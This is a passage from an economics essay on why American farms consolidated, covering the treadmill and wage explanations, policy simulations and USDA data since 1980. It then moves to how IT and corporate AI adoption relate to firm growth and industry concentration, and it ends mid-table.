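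One of the other models shows how hard it is to measure the effect. Reynolds and Timmons (1969), in *Factors Affecting Farmland Values*, estimated that an extra dollar of expected net farm income raised the value of farmland by $2.02 an acre between 1933 and 1955, and by $2.25 between 1956 and 1965. If the extra dollar is also per acre and buyers expect to receive it every year, it should be worth about $20 at an interest rate of 5 percent. The estimates are positive, as expected, but so far below $20 that buyers either expected the income to be short-lived or paid for only a small part of it.

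Levins reports that net farm income in 1997 was less than three times its 1951 level, while the income of landlords who did not farm had grown tenfold. Part of this difference must come from a change in who owned the land, because many farm children moved to town and later inherited their parents' fields. By the time Levins wrote, farmers rented more than 40 percent of the country's farmland, and landlords far outnumbered farmers. Farming had consolidated much more than land ownership had, and some families who had given up farming still received rent from the neighbours who took over.

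Levins expects agribusiness companies to compete with landlords for the gains. A company that restricted the supply of a patented seed could make the seed more valuable than the land. Levins does not estimate how much income has moved this way. The argument applies to any technology that users must buy from a few suppliers, including AI models if competition between their suppliers does not keep prices low.

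### Pushed out or drawn away

The economists Yoav Kislev and Willis Peterson proposed an explanation of farm growth that does not depend on late adopters losing money. *Relative Prices, Technology, and Farm Size* (1980) starts from the fact that the number of American farms fell from 6.3 million in 1930 to about 2.7 million in 1980, while land per farm grew more than two and a half times. *Prices, technology, and farm size* (1982) sets out the full theory and tests it. Kislev and Peterson argue that better-paid work in towns made farm labour expensive while machinery became relatively cheap, so families replaced labour with machines, and a family with more machines could work more land.

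Suppose 100 families each farm 100 acres and earn $10 an acre after paying every cost except their own labour. Each family earns $1,000, about what it could earn in town. If the town wage rises to $1,500, a family needs 150 acres to do as well. Once machinery allows one family to manage that much, the 10,000 acres support about 67 families, and the other 33 move to town. A third of the farms disappear even though the crop price hasn't changed and no family has made a loss. This is why Peterson (1980), in *The Farm Size Issue*, disputed the popular idea that farmers had been "tractored off the farm".

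The USDA Economic Research Service presents this explanation alongside the treadmill model. Both accounts involve new machines, more land per farm and fewer farmers, so those trends fit either one. Country Guide, a Canadian farm magazine, cites Kislev and Peterson's finding that replacing labour with capital explains most of the growth in farm size between 1930 and 1970. That finding also fits both accounts, because a farmer might replace workers with a tractor after wages rise or after crop prices fall.

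A better test is a period when the relative cost of labour fell. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, higher fuel costs made machinery more expensive to use, and the average American farm became slightly smaller, according to the National Research Council. This fits Kislev and Peterson's explanation, whereas the treadmill model gives no reason for farms to shrink while technology is still improving. The evidence is inconclusive because the change was small and high crop prices in the 1970s would also have helped laggards survive.

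The timing also supports the wage explanation. Tractors already supplied most farm power by 1940, but Teigen reports that the number of farms was relatively stable from 1900 to 1945 and fell substantially only from 1945 to 1970. Jobs in towns were scarce during the Depression and plentiful after the war. If falling crop prices alone had driven farmers out, many more should have left in the early 1930s, when prices collapsed. Mechanical cotton pickers in the Mississippi Delta also fit this pattern, since landowners bought them after workers had left and wages had risen.

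Hybrid corn fits the treadmill model better. Teigen notes that more than a million farms stopped growing corn between 1959 and 1964, just after the seed had finished spreading. That was half of the farms harvesting corn in 1959. Some probably switched to other crops, and the early 1960s also offered good jobs elsewhere, but the timing fits the model, which predicts exits after adoption is complete.

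The two explanations also differ on whether large farms are more efficient. In the Economic Research Service's summary, Cochrane held that larger farms are better placed to innovate and that many technologies have a break-even size. Kislev and Peterson doubted that size mattered so much. Their *Economies of Scale in Agriculture* (1991) reports that land per farm almost tripled between 1929 and 1987 while output per farm grew more than sixfold, so output per acre more than doubled. They argue that huge "food factories" would dominate if large farms had a strong cost advantage, but they found mostly family farms of many sizes. This is good evidence against a large cost advantage for the biggest farms, but it does not rule out higher costs on the smallest ones.

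The best way to separate the explanations would be to follow the families who left. Teigen suggested tracing farmers who quit farming between surveys to learn what they could earn elsewhere. Studies of rural-to-urban migration provide part of the answer. People who moved had earned less than those who stayed, and they earned more after moving. They were probably the families under most pressure on the farm, and they also had the most to gain from leaving.

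Similarly, a company of 20 people might use AI to serve twice as many clients because software is cheap compared with salaries. Some of its competitors may close because they are losing money, and others because their owners have found better-paid work. Average firm size would rise in both cases, but the early adopter would have driven its rivals out only in the first.

### Whether policy can stop the treadmill

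Teigen built a numerical model to find out whether farm policy can keep farms in business as technology spreads. It starts with 100 identical farms, each making a profit of $630. A new technology then becomes available. It uses less labour and more fertiliser, and nearly doubles a farm's output at the original prices. In each round, one or two farms switch if the new method is more profitable. New farms enter if profits exceed $900, and existing ones start to leave if profits fall below $600, which represents what farmers could earn elsewhere. The initial elasticity of demand is -0.4.

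Without any government programme, the early profits attract newcomers, and the number of farms rises to 107. The price then falls from $1 to 52 cents, and farms begin to leave. The number settles at 68, with the price at 66 cents and each farm earning about $601, slightly less than at the start. By then, landlords' total income has risen from $7,000 to about $9,300.

| Policy | Farms at the end | Adopters that later left | Rounds until the number settled | Final profit per farm | Highest cost to government |
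|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 7 | 46 | $601 | $0 |
| Price supports | 74 | 16 | 67 | $612 | $18,114 |
| Price supports and payments to idle land | 71 | 14 | 59 | $607 | $23,937 |
| Income top-ups for all farmers | 68 | 16 | 64 | $601 | $16,277 |
| $100 a year for each farmer who leaves | 65 | 6 | 43 | $708 | $4,200 |

Teigen concludes that policy "merely delays, but cannot prevent" the consequences of new technology. In the model, this holds for income top-ups, which end with the same 68 farms 18 rounds later. Price supports save six of the 32 farms that would otherwise have disappeared, but only as long as the government keeps paying. They also encourage more farms to switch to the new technology than the market can support, so 16 adopters leave instead of seven. Switching is free in the model, but a real farmer might have borrowed heavily to buy machinery before going out of business.

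The result depends heavily on the assumption that farms leave when their profit falls below what the farmer could earn elsewhere, an amount that most farm programmes do not change. Profits therefore return to about $600 almost regardless of how much the government spends. Teigen treats the numbers as illustrations because many of the model's parameters cannot be observed. When demand is more elastic, at -1.1, prices fall more slowly and more farms survive, much as under price supports but at a lower cost to the government.

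Teigen's results partly support the land version of the treadmill, Cochrane's claim that technology makes land more expensive. Price supports combined with payments for leaving land idle raise landlords' final income by about $3,400 compared with no programme, and farmers' by about $2,200. But with other plausible figures for how farms use land, the fall in crop prices outweighs the benefits of the new technology, and rents decline.

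Nelson and Cochrane (1976), in *Economic Consequences of Federal Farm Commodity Programs, 1953-72*, estimated that farm programmes raised farm prices from 1953 to 1965, which encouraged farmers to expand production so much that prices from 1968 to 1972 were lower than they would have been without the programmes. They also concluded that the programmes led to fewer and larger farms. Teigen objects that they calculated the number of farms by dividing total farmland by an average farm size that depended on investment, without considering whether individual farms were making enough money to stay in business.

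Later statistical studies are closer to Teigen's view. The National Research Council cites Luther Tweeten (1993) and Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson (2001), who found that crop programmes had no significant long-term effect on the number or size of farms. It also cites Stephan Goetz and David Debertin, who found that payments were associated with more farm exits in counties where farmers were already leaving, and with fewer exits elsewhere. This correlation does not establish whether the payments caused people to leave, but the opposite patterns would explain why national averages show little effect.

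In Teigen's simulation, the farmers who remain gain most when the government pays others to leave. An annual payment of $100 raises the income a farmer can expect after leaving, so farmers stay only if they can earn about $700. Prices and profits are higher than with no programme, and the government's highest annual cost is between a third and an eighth of what the other programmes cost. Teigen compares these payments to the dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority and the interstate highways, whose construction gave farmers other work. In the model, the number of farms that survive depends largely on the new technology, and the amount each survivor earns depends on the income available elsewhere.

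## 1980 to 2026: which kinds of farming consolidated

Every farm in Teigen's simulation grew the same crop, but American farms produce very different things. Since 1980, some kinds of farming have consolidated rapidly while others have hardly changed. The main study of these differences, *Three Decades of Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture*, by the USDA economists MacDonald, Hoppe and Newton (2018), uses confidential census records of individual farms. Farms with at least $1 million in annual sales produced 31 percent of the country's farm output by value in 1991 and 51 percent in 2015, after adjusting for price changes.

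### Why the average farm hardly grew

Between 1987 and 2012, the number of farms with at least 2,000 acres of cropland nearly doubled, from 20,638 to 38,205, while the number with 100 to 999 acres fell from 785,180 to 431,300. The average cropland per farm, among farms that had any, rose only from 241 to 251 acres. It was held down by farms with fewer than 50 acres of cropland, which increased from about 674,000 to 798,000.

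Some of this increase comes from how USDA counts farms. Since 1974 it has defined a farm as any place that sells, or normally would sell, at least $1,000 of farm products a year. USDA does not adjust that sum for inflation, so more places qualify as farms as prices rise. The census also got better at finding small farms. Daniel Sumner (2014) points out in *American Farms Keep Growing* that less than two acres of corn is enough to qualify, and that farming is a costly hobby for many owners of tiny farms, who live on pensions or other jobs. The number of very small farms has since stopped growing. Farms of one to nine acres fell from 273,000 in 2017 to 235,000 in 2022, according to Agri-Pulse's *Decrease in small, midsized farms highlighted in ag census*.

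MacDonald and colleagues therefore use the midpoint, the farm size at which half of all acres are on larger farms and half on smaller ones. Suppose ten farms have 100 acres each, so the average and the midpoint are both 100. Later one farm has 600 acres, four have 90 and five have 8. The average is still 100, but the midpoint is now 600, because the largest farm has more than half of the land. The midpoint for American cropland rose from 650 acres in 1987 to 1,201 in 2012.

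### Crops consolidated steadily

Between 1987 and 2012, the midpoint rose in 53 of the 55 crops the study covered and at least doubled in 40. For corn it rose from 200 acres to 600. Part of the increase came from specialisation. A farm that grows 200 acres each of corn, soybeans and wheat can drop wheat and grow 300 acres each of corn and soybeans without gaining any land. In 2015, 57 percent of corn came from farms that grew no more than two crops, up from 37 percent in 1996. But the midpoint for all cropland, which specialisation does not affect, also nearly doubled.

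Consolidation appeared to slow after 2007. The cropland midpoint rose by only 9 percent between 2007 and 2012, and the share of sales from million-dollar farms rose by less than one percentage point. An annual USDA survey then showed no increase in the midpoint from 2012 to 2015. The next census showed that the slowdown had been temporary. *MacDonald: Tracking Ag Consolidation*, a summary of later research, reports that the midpoint reached 1,445 acres in 2017, up 20 percent in five years. *Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture Continues* (MacDonald 2020) reports that the share of cropland on farms with at least 2,000 acres of cropland rose from 36 to 41 percent.

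Crop prices could explain both the pause and the recovery. Sumner notes that farm prices rose by about 40 percent from 2002 to 2007 and by another third after that. High prices let high-cost farms stay in business, as the treadmill model predicts, and low margins from 2014 to 2019 would have pushed more of them out. Two short periods are weak evidence, though, and part of the apparent pause in sales may come from an error in adjusting for prices, which moved very differently from crop to crop.

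Farms were still consolidating in 2022, when the census counted 1.9 million, 7 percent fewer than in 2017. Only the group with 5,000 acres or more grew, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Farms and Farmland* (2024). The Johns Hopkins Center for Livable Future's *Farmland Consolidation* (2026) reports that farms of at least 2,000 acres held 61 percent of farmland in 2022, up from 52 percent in 2002. The 61 percent is not comparable with the 41 percent for 2017, because it includes pasture and the 2017 figure covers only cropland. By 2025 the number of farms had fallen to 1.865 million, according to RFD News' *U.S. Farms Decline Again While Operations Continue Expanding*.

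Pasture, which makes up about 45 percent of American farmland, became less concentrated. Ranches with at least 10,000 acres of pasture held 51 percent of the total in 1987 and 43 percent in 2017. MacDonald and colleagues explain that some large ranches sold small plots for holiday and retirement homes, whose buyers may keep a few animals.

### Livestock changed in bursts

The midpoints that MacDonald reports for livestock changed suddenly, and at different times for different animals.

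| Midpoint farm | 1987 | 1997 | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogs sold or moved on in a year | 1,200 | 11,000 | 30,000 | 51,300 |
| Milk cows in the herd | 80 | 140 | 570 | 1,300 |
| Egg-laying hens in the flock | 117,839 | 300,000 | 872,500 | 1,200,000 |
| Meat chickens sold or moved on in a year | 300,000 | 480,000 | 681,600 | 744,000 |
| Beef cows in the herd | 89 | 100 | 110 | 120 |

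The hog midpoint increased ninefold in the first decade, while the dairy midpoint grew slowly until 1997 and then quadrupled in ten years. Chicken farming went through a similar change in the 1960s and 1970s. These rapid changes came when producers reorganised the whole business. Hog farmers moved their animals into climate-controlled buildings and bought feed instead of growing it, which made the work regular enough to repeat at many sites. In 2015, 31 percent of hog production came from farms that harvested no crops, up from 14 percent in 1996.

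Large dairy herds have much lower costs per pound of milk than small ones. In a farmdoc daily (2024) comparison of herds of different sizes between 2016 and 2022, feed costs differed by at most $2.50 per 100 pounds of milk, but all other costs ranged from $8.37 to $27.96. Small herds are therefore the first to lose money when milk prices fall. The number of dairy farms fell by 39 percent between 2017 and 2022, while the national herd stayed at about 9.4 million cows. Farms with at least 1,000 cows had 17 percent of the country's cows in 1997 and 65 percent in 2022, according to Agri-Pulse's *Nearly four of ten dairy farms disappeared in five years*. Because the total hardly changed, large farms could only have expanded at the expense of smaller ones. Dairy is one of the clearest modern examples of the kind of concentration that people fear from AI.

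Beef cow herds that raise calves hardly consolidated, and the midpoint herd grew by only 31 cows in 30 years. The cows graze over wide areas, and the machinery that lets one family farm more cropland has done little to help a family look after more cows. In 2017, 729,046 farms still had beef cows, while only 54,599 had milk cows. Drovers' *Fewer Cows, Fewer Ranchers* claims that consolidation is nowhere more prevalent than in beef, because 79 percent of owners have fewer than 50 cows and together hold only a quarter of the cows. Those figures are evidence of inequality at one moment, not of consolidation over time.

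### Was technology the cause?

MacDonald and Hoppe (2018), in *Examining Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture*, call technology the primary driver of consolidation. Faster tractors and harvesters, satellite guidance and seeds that tolerate weedkiller all reduced the time a farmer spends on each acre. They support this partly by ruling out policy. Federal payments go mainly to field crops such as corn, but vegetables, fruit and hogs consolidated as well. Consolidation was also rapid before the government greatly expanded crop insurance in the mid-1990s. This makes subsidies an unlikely main cause, but it does not by itself establish that technology was the cause, because low interest rates or better jobs in town would also have affected all kinds of farming.

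Machinery costs offer more direct evidence. *Drivers of Consolidation and Structural Change in Production Agriculture* (Langemeier and Boehlje, 2017) reports that Illinois crop farms of 1,000 acres had $640 invested in machinery per acre in 2015, compared with $590 for farms of 2,000 acres and $540 for farms of 3,000 acres. If a farm loses 12 percent of that value each year to wear and interest, the largest farms save about $12 an acre compared with the smallest. Corn brought in around $760 an acre nationally in 2009 to 2011, by Sumner's figures, so the saving is under 2 percent of revenue. That matters when margins are thin but is hardly enough to explain why farms doubled in size. Large farms also lease machinery more often, which could make their investment look smaller than it is.

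Differences in profit are larger. MacDonald and colleagues found that farms with sales of at least $5 million earned a higher return on assets than every smaller group in almost every year from 1996 to 2015. This gives farmers a strong reason to expand, but it may also mean that the most capable farmers already run the largest farms.

Sumner favours that second possibility. Costs per unit fall steeply up to a moderate size and then level off, so lower costs alone do not explain why farms grow beyond it. Sumner argues that capable managers gain more from new technology, outbid weaker ones for land and need a large farm to earn what they could make elsewhere. Among farmers who also had outside jobs in 2010, 58 percent of those with farm sales of at least $250,000 had attended college, compared with 45 percent of those with sales of $50,000 to $249,999. The gap is modest, and schooling is only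 a rough measure of skill. Sumner also notes that no published study had tested Kislev and Peterson's wage explanation on recent data, and that most commercial farms no longer fit its assumption that one family does most of the work.

The National Research Council describes two older studies that compared states. Lawrence Busch and colleagues (1984) found that, between 1915 and 1973, public spending on farm research went together with larger farms and more farms of at least 1,000 acres. In the same work that produced their finding on crop programmes, Huffman and Evenson used data from 1950 to 1982 and concluded that public research and education mattered at least as much for farm size as private research and market forces. Both results are correlations, and states with large farms may have been more willing to pay for research. Neither study covers the years after 1982, and because private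 companies developed most farm machinery, the studies provide little evidence about the machines that MacDonald and Hoppe consider important.

### Subsidies, credit and retirement

Economists disagree about whether subsidies speed up consolidation. Nigel Key and Michael Roberts followed individual farms through several censuses and concluded that payments encouraged farms to grow. Sumner objects that much of their result comes from tiny farms and that the census does not record which programme each farm's payments came from. Some programmes clearly slowed consolidation. A payment that raised milk prices kept some very small New England dairies open for longer, and tobacco farms consolidated rapidly after the government ended a programme that had limited production.

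The latest figures do not settle the question. *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lacy, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that small family farms received 46 percent of government farm payments in 2024 and produced 17 percent of output. Large family farms, those with sales of at least $1 million, received 27 percent and produced half. But much of the small farms' money came from a programme that pays owners to set land aside for conservation. Large family farms received 46 percent of the payments that rise when prices or revenues fall, roughly in line with their share of output.

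Large farms can borrow and save more easily than small ones. Langemeier and Boehlje point out that large farms keep better accounts and that their owners spend a smaller share of profit on living costs. For example, if a farm with $2 million in assets earns 5 percent, or $100,000, and the family spends $80,000, the farm can grow by 1 percent a year. If a farm with $10 million earns the same 5 percent, or $500,000, and its owners take $150,000, it can grow by 3.5 percent. The gap between the two farms widens even though neither has better technology or lower costs.

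Retirement determines when land becomes available. Large farms usually expand by renting land, often from retired farmers or their relatives, according to MacDonald and Hoppe. In AgWeb's *Consolidation Concerns Rise As Economists Expect Stagnation or Continued Stress* (2025), Langemeier says that more farmers retire when margins are low. As in earlier decades, it is hard to tell whether farmers leave by choice or because of financial pressure. A Wisconsin professor quoted in Farm Policy News' *Number of U.S. Farms Shrank by 15,000 in 2025* (2026) describes dairy farmers in their mid-60s for whom milking 150 cows no longer makes sense. Many of them would have left eventually, but high costs probably made the decision easier and may have discouraged successors.

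The most convincing account combines these causes. Technology let one family run a much larger farm, retiring farmers gave up land, and farms with good managers and savings were best placed to take it over. Subsidies had more effect on how fast particular crops consolidated than on whether they did.

New technology does not always favour large farms. A large rotating milking parlour lets four or five workers milk 2,500 to 3,000 cows three times a day, but only a very large farm can use one fully. A milking robot serves about 70 cows, so a farm with 700 buys ten, and its cost per cow is about the same as on a farm with 70. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that such robots could help smaller dairies, and that driverless tractors could do the same for crop farms. Langemeier and Boehlje expect larger farms to benefit more, because robots and data analysis take management time and a large farm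 can give one person the job. Robots had not reversed the shift to larger dairy farms by 2022, when nearly two-thirds of cows were on farms with at least 1,000.

### Large farms did not gain power over prices

Even the largest farms are small compared with their markets. If every American milk cow were in a herd of 10,000, there would still be 940 dairy farms and the HHI would be about 11. Egg production is far more consolidated, but Sumner writes that dozens of farms compete in most egg markets. Wine grapes from a famous vineyard are a rare exception, because buyers will pay more for grapes grown in that particular place.

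Families also still run most large farms. In 2015 they owned 90 percent of the farms with at least $1 million in sales and produced 83 percent of that group's output. MacDonald and Hoppe explain that a family business can reach most of the available economies of scale, and that knowledge of local soil and weather is hard to manage from a distance. The USDA Economic Research Service puts family farms' share of all output at 85 percent in 2024, down from 89 percent in 2015. Family farms are defined by ownership, and much of the work on large farms is done by others. Hired and contract workers provided 72 percent of the hours in 2015 on farms with sales of $1 million to $5 million.

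Farm statistics can hide control by larger companies. Small farms accounted for 46 percent of hog and poultry production in 2015, but many of them raise animals that belong to a processing company, and USDA measures their size by the fees they receive. The census also counts each farm separately even when one company owns several. MacDonald and colleagues give the example of Iowa Select Farms, which had 165,000 sows on 42 farms.

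The companies that sell to farmers and buy from them are much more concentrated than farms. Four meatpackers slaughter roughly 85 percent of the country's grain-fed cattle, which implies an HHI of at least 1,800. After mergers in 2017 and 2018, Bayer and Corteva supplied roughly 70 percent of corn seed, which implies at least 2,450. Deere and two rivals sell most large tractors and harvesters. Makers of nitrogen fertiliser have also merged, mainly because of economies of scale, according to a 2026 Illinois Extension podcast that gives the same main reason for consolidation on farms. High concentration does not prove that these companies overcharge, but Sumner writes that the firms with market power in agriculture are usually further down the supply chain.

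Some of them now operate at several stages. A report that House Rules Committee Democrats posted in 2020 describes large pork producers that own slaughterhouses and grain elevators, and retailers such as Walmart and Costco that have started producing dairy, beef or chicken. Even a large farm that sells to such a company may have few other buyers nearby.

Precision agriculture uses detailed data about each part of a field to decide, for example, how much fertiliser to apply. In the 2022 Iowa Farm Poll, 78 percent of farmers agreed that it would increase profits for machinery and technology companies. The sociologist J. Arbuckle cites this figure in Kiowa County Press' *Iowa farmers concerned with e-data use by corporations*. Arbuckle, Hollis and Dentzman of Iowa State University analysed the poll in the Center for Agricultural and Rural Development's *Farm Poll Examines Farmers' Use and Opinions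 of Precision Agriculture*.

Farmers agreed with a weaker statement than the claim that manufacturers take most of the gain. A farmer could believe that the equipment pays for itself and that its manufacturer does well too, and Arbuckle says the benefits of precision agriculture are clear. The poll also measures opinion in one state, not profits. More than half of the respondents thought too much technology could lead to mass consolidation, more corporate operations and fewer family farms. The USDA figures support the fear of consolidation much better than the fear of corporate farming, since families owned most of the farms that took over the land.

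## 1990 to 2018: computers, early AI and the growth of large firms

A company with good software can use it in every branch it opens, in any town, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. Farmers could not expand as easily with tractors, because each tractor could work only so many acres and a faster one was useful only if there were more fields within reach. Even the most successful farmers had to wait for land.

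If a retail chain spends $10 million on a stock-tracking system that saves $50,000 a store, it needs 200 stores to break even. A chain of 100 stores would lose $5 million, and a chain of 1,000 would gain $40 million. The larger chain could then spend another $10 million on an improvement that saves $15,000 a store and gain $5 million more, while the same improvement would save the smaller chain only $1.5 million. With farm machines such as milking robots, the advantage of size levels off much sooner, because a larger farm has to buy more of them.

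*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Walmart used software to manage its supply chain and copy its way of working to new stores. Walmart's market share rose from 9 percent in 1987 to about 30 percent around 2000.

Their model of information technology (IT) is based on this kind of copying. IT closes part of the cost gap between each of a firm's branches and the cheapest one. If three branches have unit costs of $10, $9 and $7 and software closes half of the gap, the costs become $8.50, $8 and $7. A firm with one branch gains nothing until it opens another. Firms pay for the software before they decide how much to sell. The same assumption appears in Maarten De Ridder's 2024 model, which links intangible inputs such as software to rising concentration.

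Firms that grow by opening branches in new towns can raise national concentration without reducing choice in any one town. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg, in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, found that American services, retail and wholesale became more concentrated nationally between 1977 and 2013 because firms entered more local markets. The top 10 percent of firms expanded this way most, but smaller firms did too. For example, if ten equal towns each have one independent shop, the national HHI is 1,000 and the HHI in each town is 10,000. If a chain then opens in every town and takes half the sales, each town has two shops instead of one. The national HHI rises to 2,750, while the HHI in each town falls to 5,000.

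Computers did not always favour large firms. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, found that American industries that invested more in IT went on to have smaller firms, especially two to three years after the investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now explain this by arguing that early systems made it easier to buy from outside suppliers, while later ones made it easier for headquarters to manage distant branches. They proposed this after the trend had reversed, so it is weak evidence about what the next technology will do.

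### Superstar firms

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used the US Economic Census, which covers businesses every five years, to study 676 industries from 1982 to 2012. The sectors they covered account for about 80 percent of the country's employment and output. Industries became more concentrated on average, whether measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index or by the share of sales held by the four or the twenty largest firms. In retail, the average share of the top four rose from 30 percent in the 1990s to above 40 percent in the 2010s, according to ProMarket. The largest firms' share of sales grew faster than their share of employment.

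Autor and colleagues call the most productive firms in an industry superstars. These firms have high markups and a low labour share, the fraction of value added paid to workers. In their model, a firm's labour share equals a constant, which reflects how much production depends on labour, divided by the firm's markup. If the constant is 0.75, an ordinary firm with a markup of 1.25 pays workers 60 percent of its value added, and a superstar with a markup of 1.5 pays 50 percent. When superstars grow from 20 to 60 percent of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share falls from 58 to 54 percent, even though each firm's labour share stays the same.

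Tougher competition could cause this shift. If buyers can compare prices more easily, weak firms shrink or close and the best ones grow. Each firm's markup falls, but more sales go to firms with high markups. In the model, the effects of these two changes on the industry's labour share cancel exactly if productivity follows a Pareto distribution, as economists usually assume. The labour share falls only if productivity is more unequal between firms than that.

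The census data fit the superstar account. Labour shares fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, mainly because sales shifted to firms with lower labour shares. Larger firms had higher markups, and the average markup weighted by size rose more than the unweighted average. In farming, by contrast, even the largest farms still had to accept the market price.

Weaker enforcement of competition law could also have made industries more concentrated. Autor and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the main reason, because similar trends appeared in Europe, where enforcement was stricter, and because the American industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and innovation. However, globalisation, online price comparison and cheaper software could all have produced the same pattern.

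### Did software cause the concentration?

In *Information Technology & Industry Concentration*, a 2017 working paper that became a journal article in 2020, Bessen found that industries that used more proprietary IT systems were more concentrated and became more so over time. In these industries, the top four firms also had higher profit margins relative to the rest. Part of the higher margins may cover the cost of the software, so they are not necessarily pure profit.

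Bessen had to separate the effect of software from the possibility that large firms simply buy more of it. To do this, he used an instrument, something that affects IT use but should have no other effect on the outcome. He chose the share of an industry's workers in sedentary jobs, because people who work at desks are more likely to use computers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same instrument with confidential records on about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013. The firms averaged 3,850 workers and $1.1 billion in sales. The estimates imply very different effects from spending 10 percent more on IT per worker.

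| Method | Higher sales | Higher employment a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Following the same firms from year to year | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Comparing changes over five years | 0.2% | none |
| Using desk work as an instrument | 6.3% | none |

All three methods suggest that IT raised sales more than employment, but their estimates of the effect on sales vary widely. Using the instrument raised the estimate sixfold, though it should have lowered it if strong firms were just buying more computers. Poor data on IT spending could explain part of the increase. The instrument also differs only between industries, so it cannot show whether a firm that bought more software outgrew its direct competitors. An insurer may have higher sales per worker than a restaurant for reasons unrelated to computers. Comparing only industries within the same broad group hardly changed the estimate, but related industries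 can differ in similar ways. The smaller estimates are therefore safer to rely on.

IT helped large firms most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided firms into five groups by size, the effect of IT on sales rose with each larger group and was clearly above zero only for the larger firms. Firms that spent more on IT also opened more branches and entered more places, as the copying model predicts. In that model, the effect on concentration depends on which firm invests. In a town with nine firms, the HHI rises if a firm with over 20 percent of sales invests and falls if a small enough firm does.

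The effect on whole industries was modest. Across 815 industries, doubling IT spending between 2004 and 2013 was associated with a rise of about 6 percent in the HHI, for example from 1,000 to 1,057. Differences in IT growth accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variation in industries' changes in concentration. In the abstract of the 2023 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call IT investment "one of the main driving forces" of rising concentration, a stronger claim than these numbers support.

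Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, estimated a larger role for IT in France. Larger French firms used IT more intensively, so they gained most when it became cheaper. In the paper's model, the fall in IT prices after 1990 explains about half of the rise in French concentration. That estimate depends on the model correctly predicting how firms would have behaved if prices had not fallen.

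### When laggards cannot copy

The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates offer a competing explanation, in which knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to laggards. In Cochrane's treadmill, the windfall ends because other farmers copy the early adopter. If nobody could copy the new method, the first farm in the earlier example would keep earning $360 while its neighbours earned $100. Slower copying could raise concentration even if software gave large firms no special advantage, because leaders would keep their lead for longer.

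Patent data fit this account. Forman and Goldfarb (2020), in *Concentration and Agglomeration of IT Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, found that a growing share of American IT patents belonged to a few firms. This does not show that laggards were learning more slowly, because a patent publishes how an invention works even though it stops competitors from using it. Autor and colleagues found faster innovation in industries that were becoming more concentrated, but the leaders alone could have produced it, so this does not show how quickly laggards were learning either.

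The two explanations overlap when a firm keeps its software to itself, but they differ on how much renting software would help small firms. If fixed costs are the main obstacle, a small firm that lags behind could catch up by renting software instead of building it. Renting a general tool would help much less if the main obstacle is knowledge that leading firms keep private.

### What companies did with AI before ChatGPT

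In the 2010s, companies outside the technology industry began hiring specialists to build systems that made predictions from the companies' own data. JPMorgan Chase used AI to predict which loans would go unpaid, Caterpillar used it to manage its stock of parts, and UnitedHealth used it to support medical billing. Many companies can now rent a general-purpose system that does such work, but few could then, so they needed data and people who knew how to use it.

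Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured a firm's AI investment as the growth in the share of its American employees who worked on AI. To identify these employees, they first used 180 million American job advertisements to calculate how often each of about 15,000 skills appeared with AI or its main branches, such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a programming tool for machine learning, appeared with them 90 percent of the time, and Microsoft Office 0.3 percent. They then searched for the 67 most AI-related terms in a database of 535 million people's job histories, including their job descriptions, patents and publications.

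In 2018, only 0.29 percent of employees at listed American companies worked on AI, up from 0.04 percent in 2007. The typical company's share had not risen since 2010. Larger companies and those with more cash invested most in AI. Babina and colleagues left technology companies out of their main analysis to study firms that used AI rather than those that invented it.

A study of 1,052 companies compared their growth from 2010 to 2018 with the increase in their AI workers. Companies with an increase one standard deviation larger (a measure of how much companies typically differ) had about 20 percent more growth in sales, 18 percent more in employment and 22 percent more in market value. They also registered about 13 percent more trademarks and 23 percent more product patents.

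Productivity hardly changed, whether measured by sales per worker or by total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital. If a company with sales of $1 billion and 4,000 workers grew by these amounts, its sales per worker would rise only from $250,000 to about $253,000. Costs rose about as fast as sales. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped companies develop new products rather than make existing ones more cheaply. They also found no change in markups, so there was no sign that AI gave the companies more market power.

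This differs from the treadmill, in which every farm sells the same product. A company that sells a new product can grow without lowering its competitors' prices, although it may still take their customers.

### Did AI make companies grow?

Growing companies can afford more specialists, so growth might lead to AI hiring rather than result from it. Babina and colleagues tested this by following companies year by year. Those that hired more AI workers had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales did not rise until two to three years afterwards. The results also held after controlling for growth between 2000 and 2008 and for investment in robots and other IT.

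They also used an instrument based on where companies had recruited before AI became popular in business, around 2012. Some universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, were already strong in AI research. A company where 40 of 100 scientists and engineers in 2010 had graduated from such universities would later find it easier to hire AI specialists than a company where only 5 of 100 had. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of new graduates going into AI jobs tripled to about 1.5 percent at these universities and stayed below 0.5 percent elsewhere.

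With all of Babina and colleagues' controls, this method gave larger effects, of 32 percent for sales and 33 percent for employment. But the estimates are imprecise, ranging for sales from about 2 to over 60 percent. The researchers controlled for links to highly ranked universities and to those strong in computer science generally. They also showed that companies with links to universities strong in AI had not grown faster between 2000 and 2008. These tests cannot rule out that graduates of the universities strong in AI brought other skills that became valuable only in the 2010s.

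The causal evidence is therefore stronger than in most studies of technology and firm size, and it makes it unlikely that the growth simply reflects rich companies buying AI. The size of the effect is much less certain. Babina and colleagues warn that hiring specialists alone would not produce such growth, because a company also has to spend on developing and making the new products.

### Who gained, and what happened to industries

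Babina and colleagues divided the companies in each sector into thirds by 2010 employment. The table shows the extra growth from 2010 to 2018 associated with a one-standard-deviation larger increase in AI workers.

| Size in 2010 | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | -0.1% | -2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
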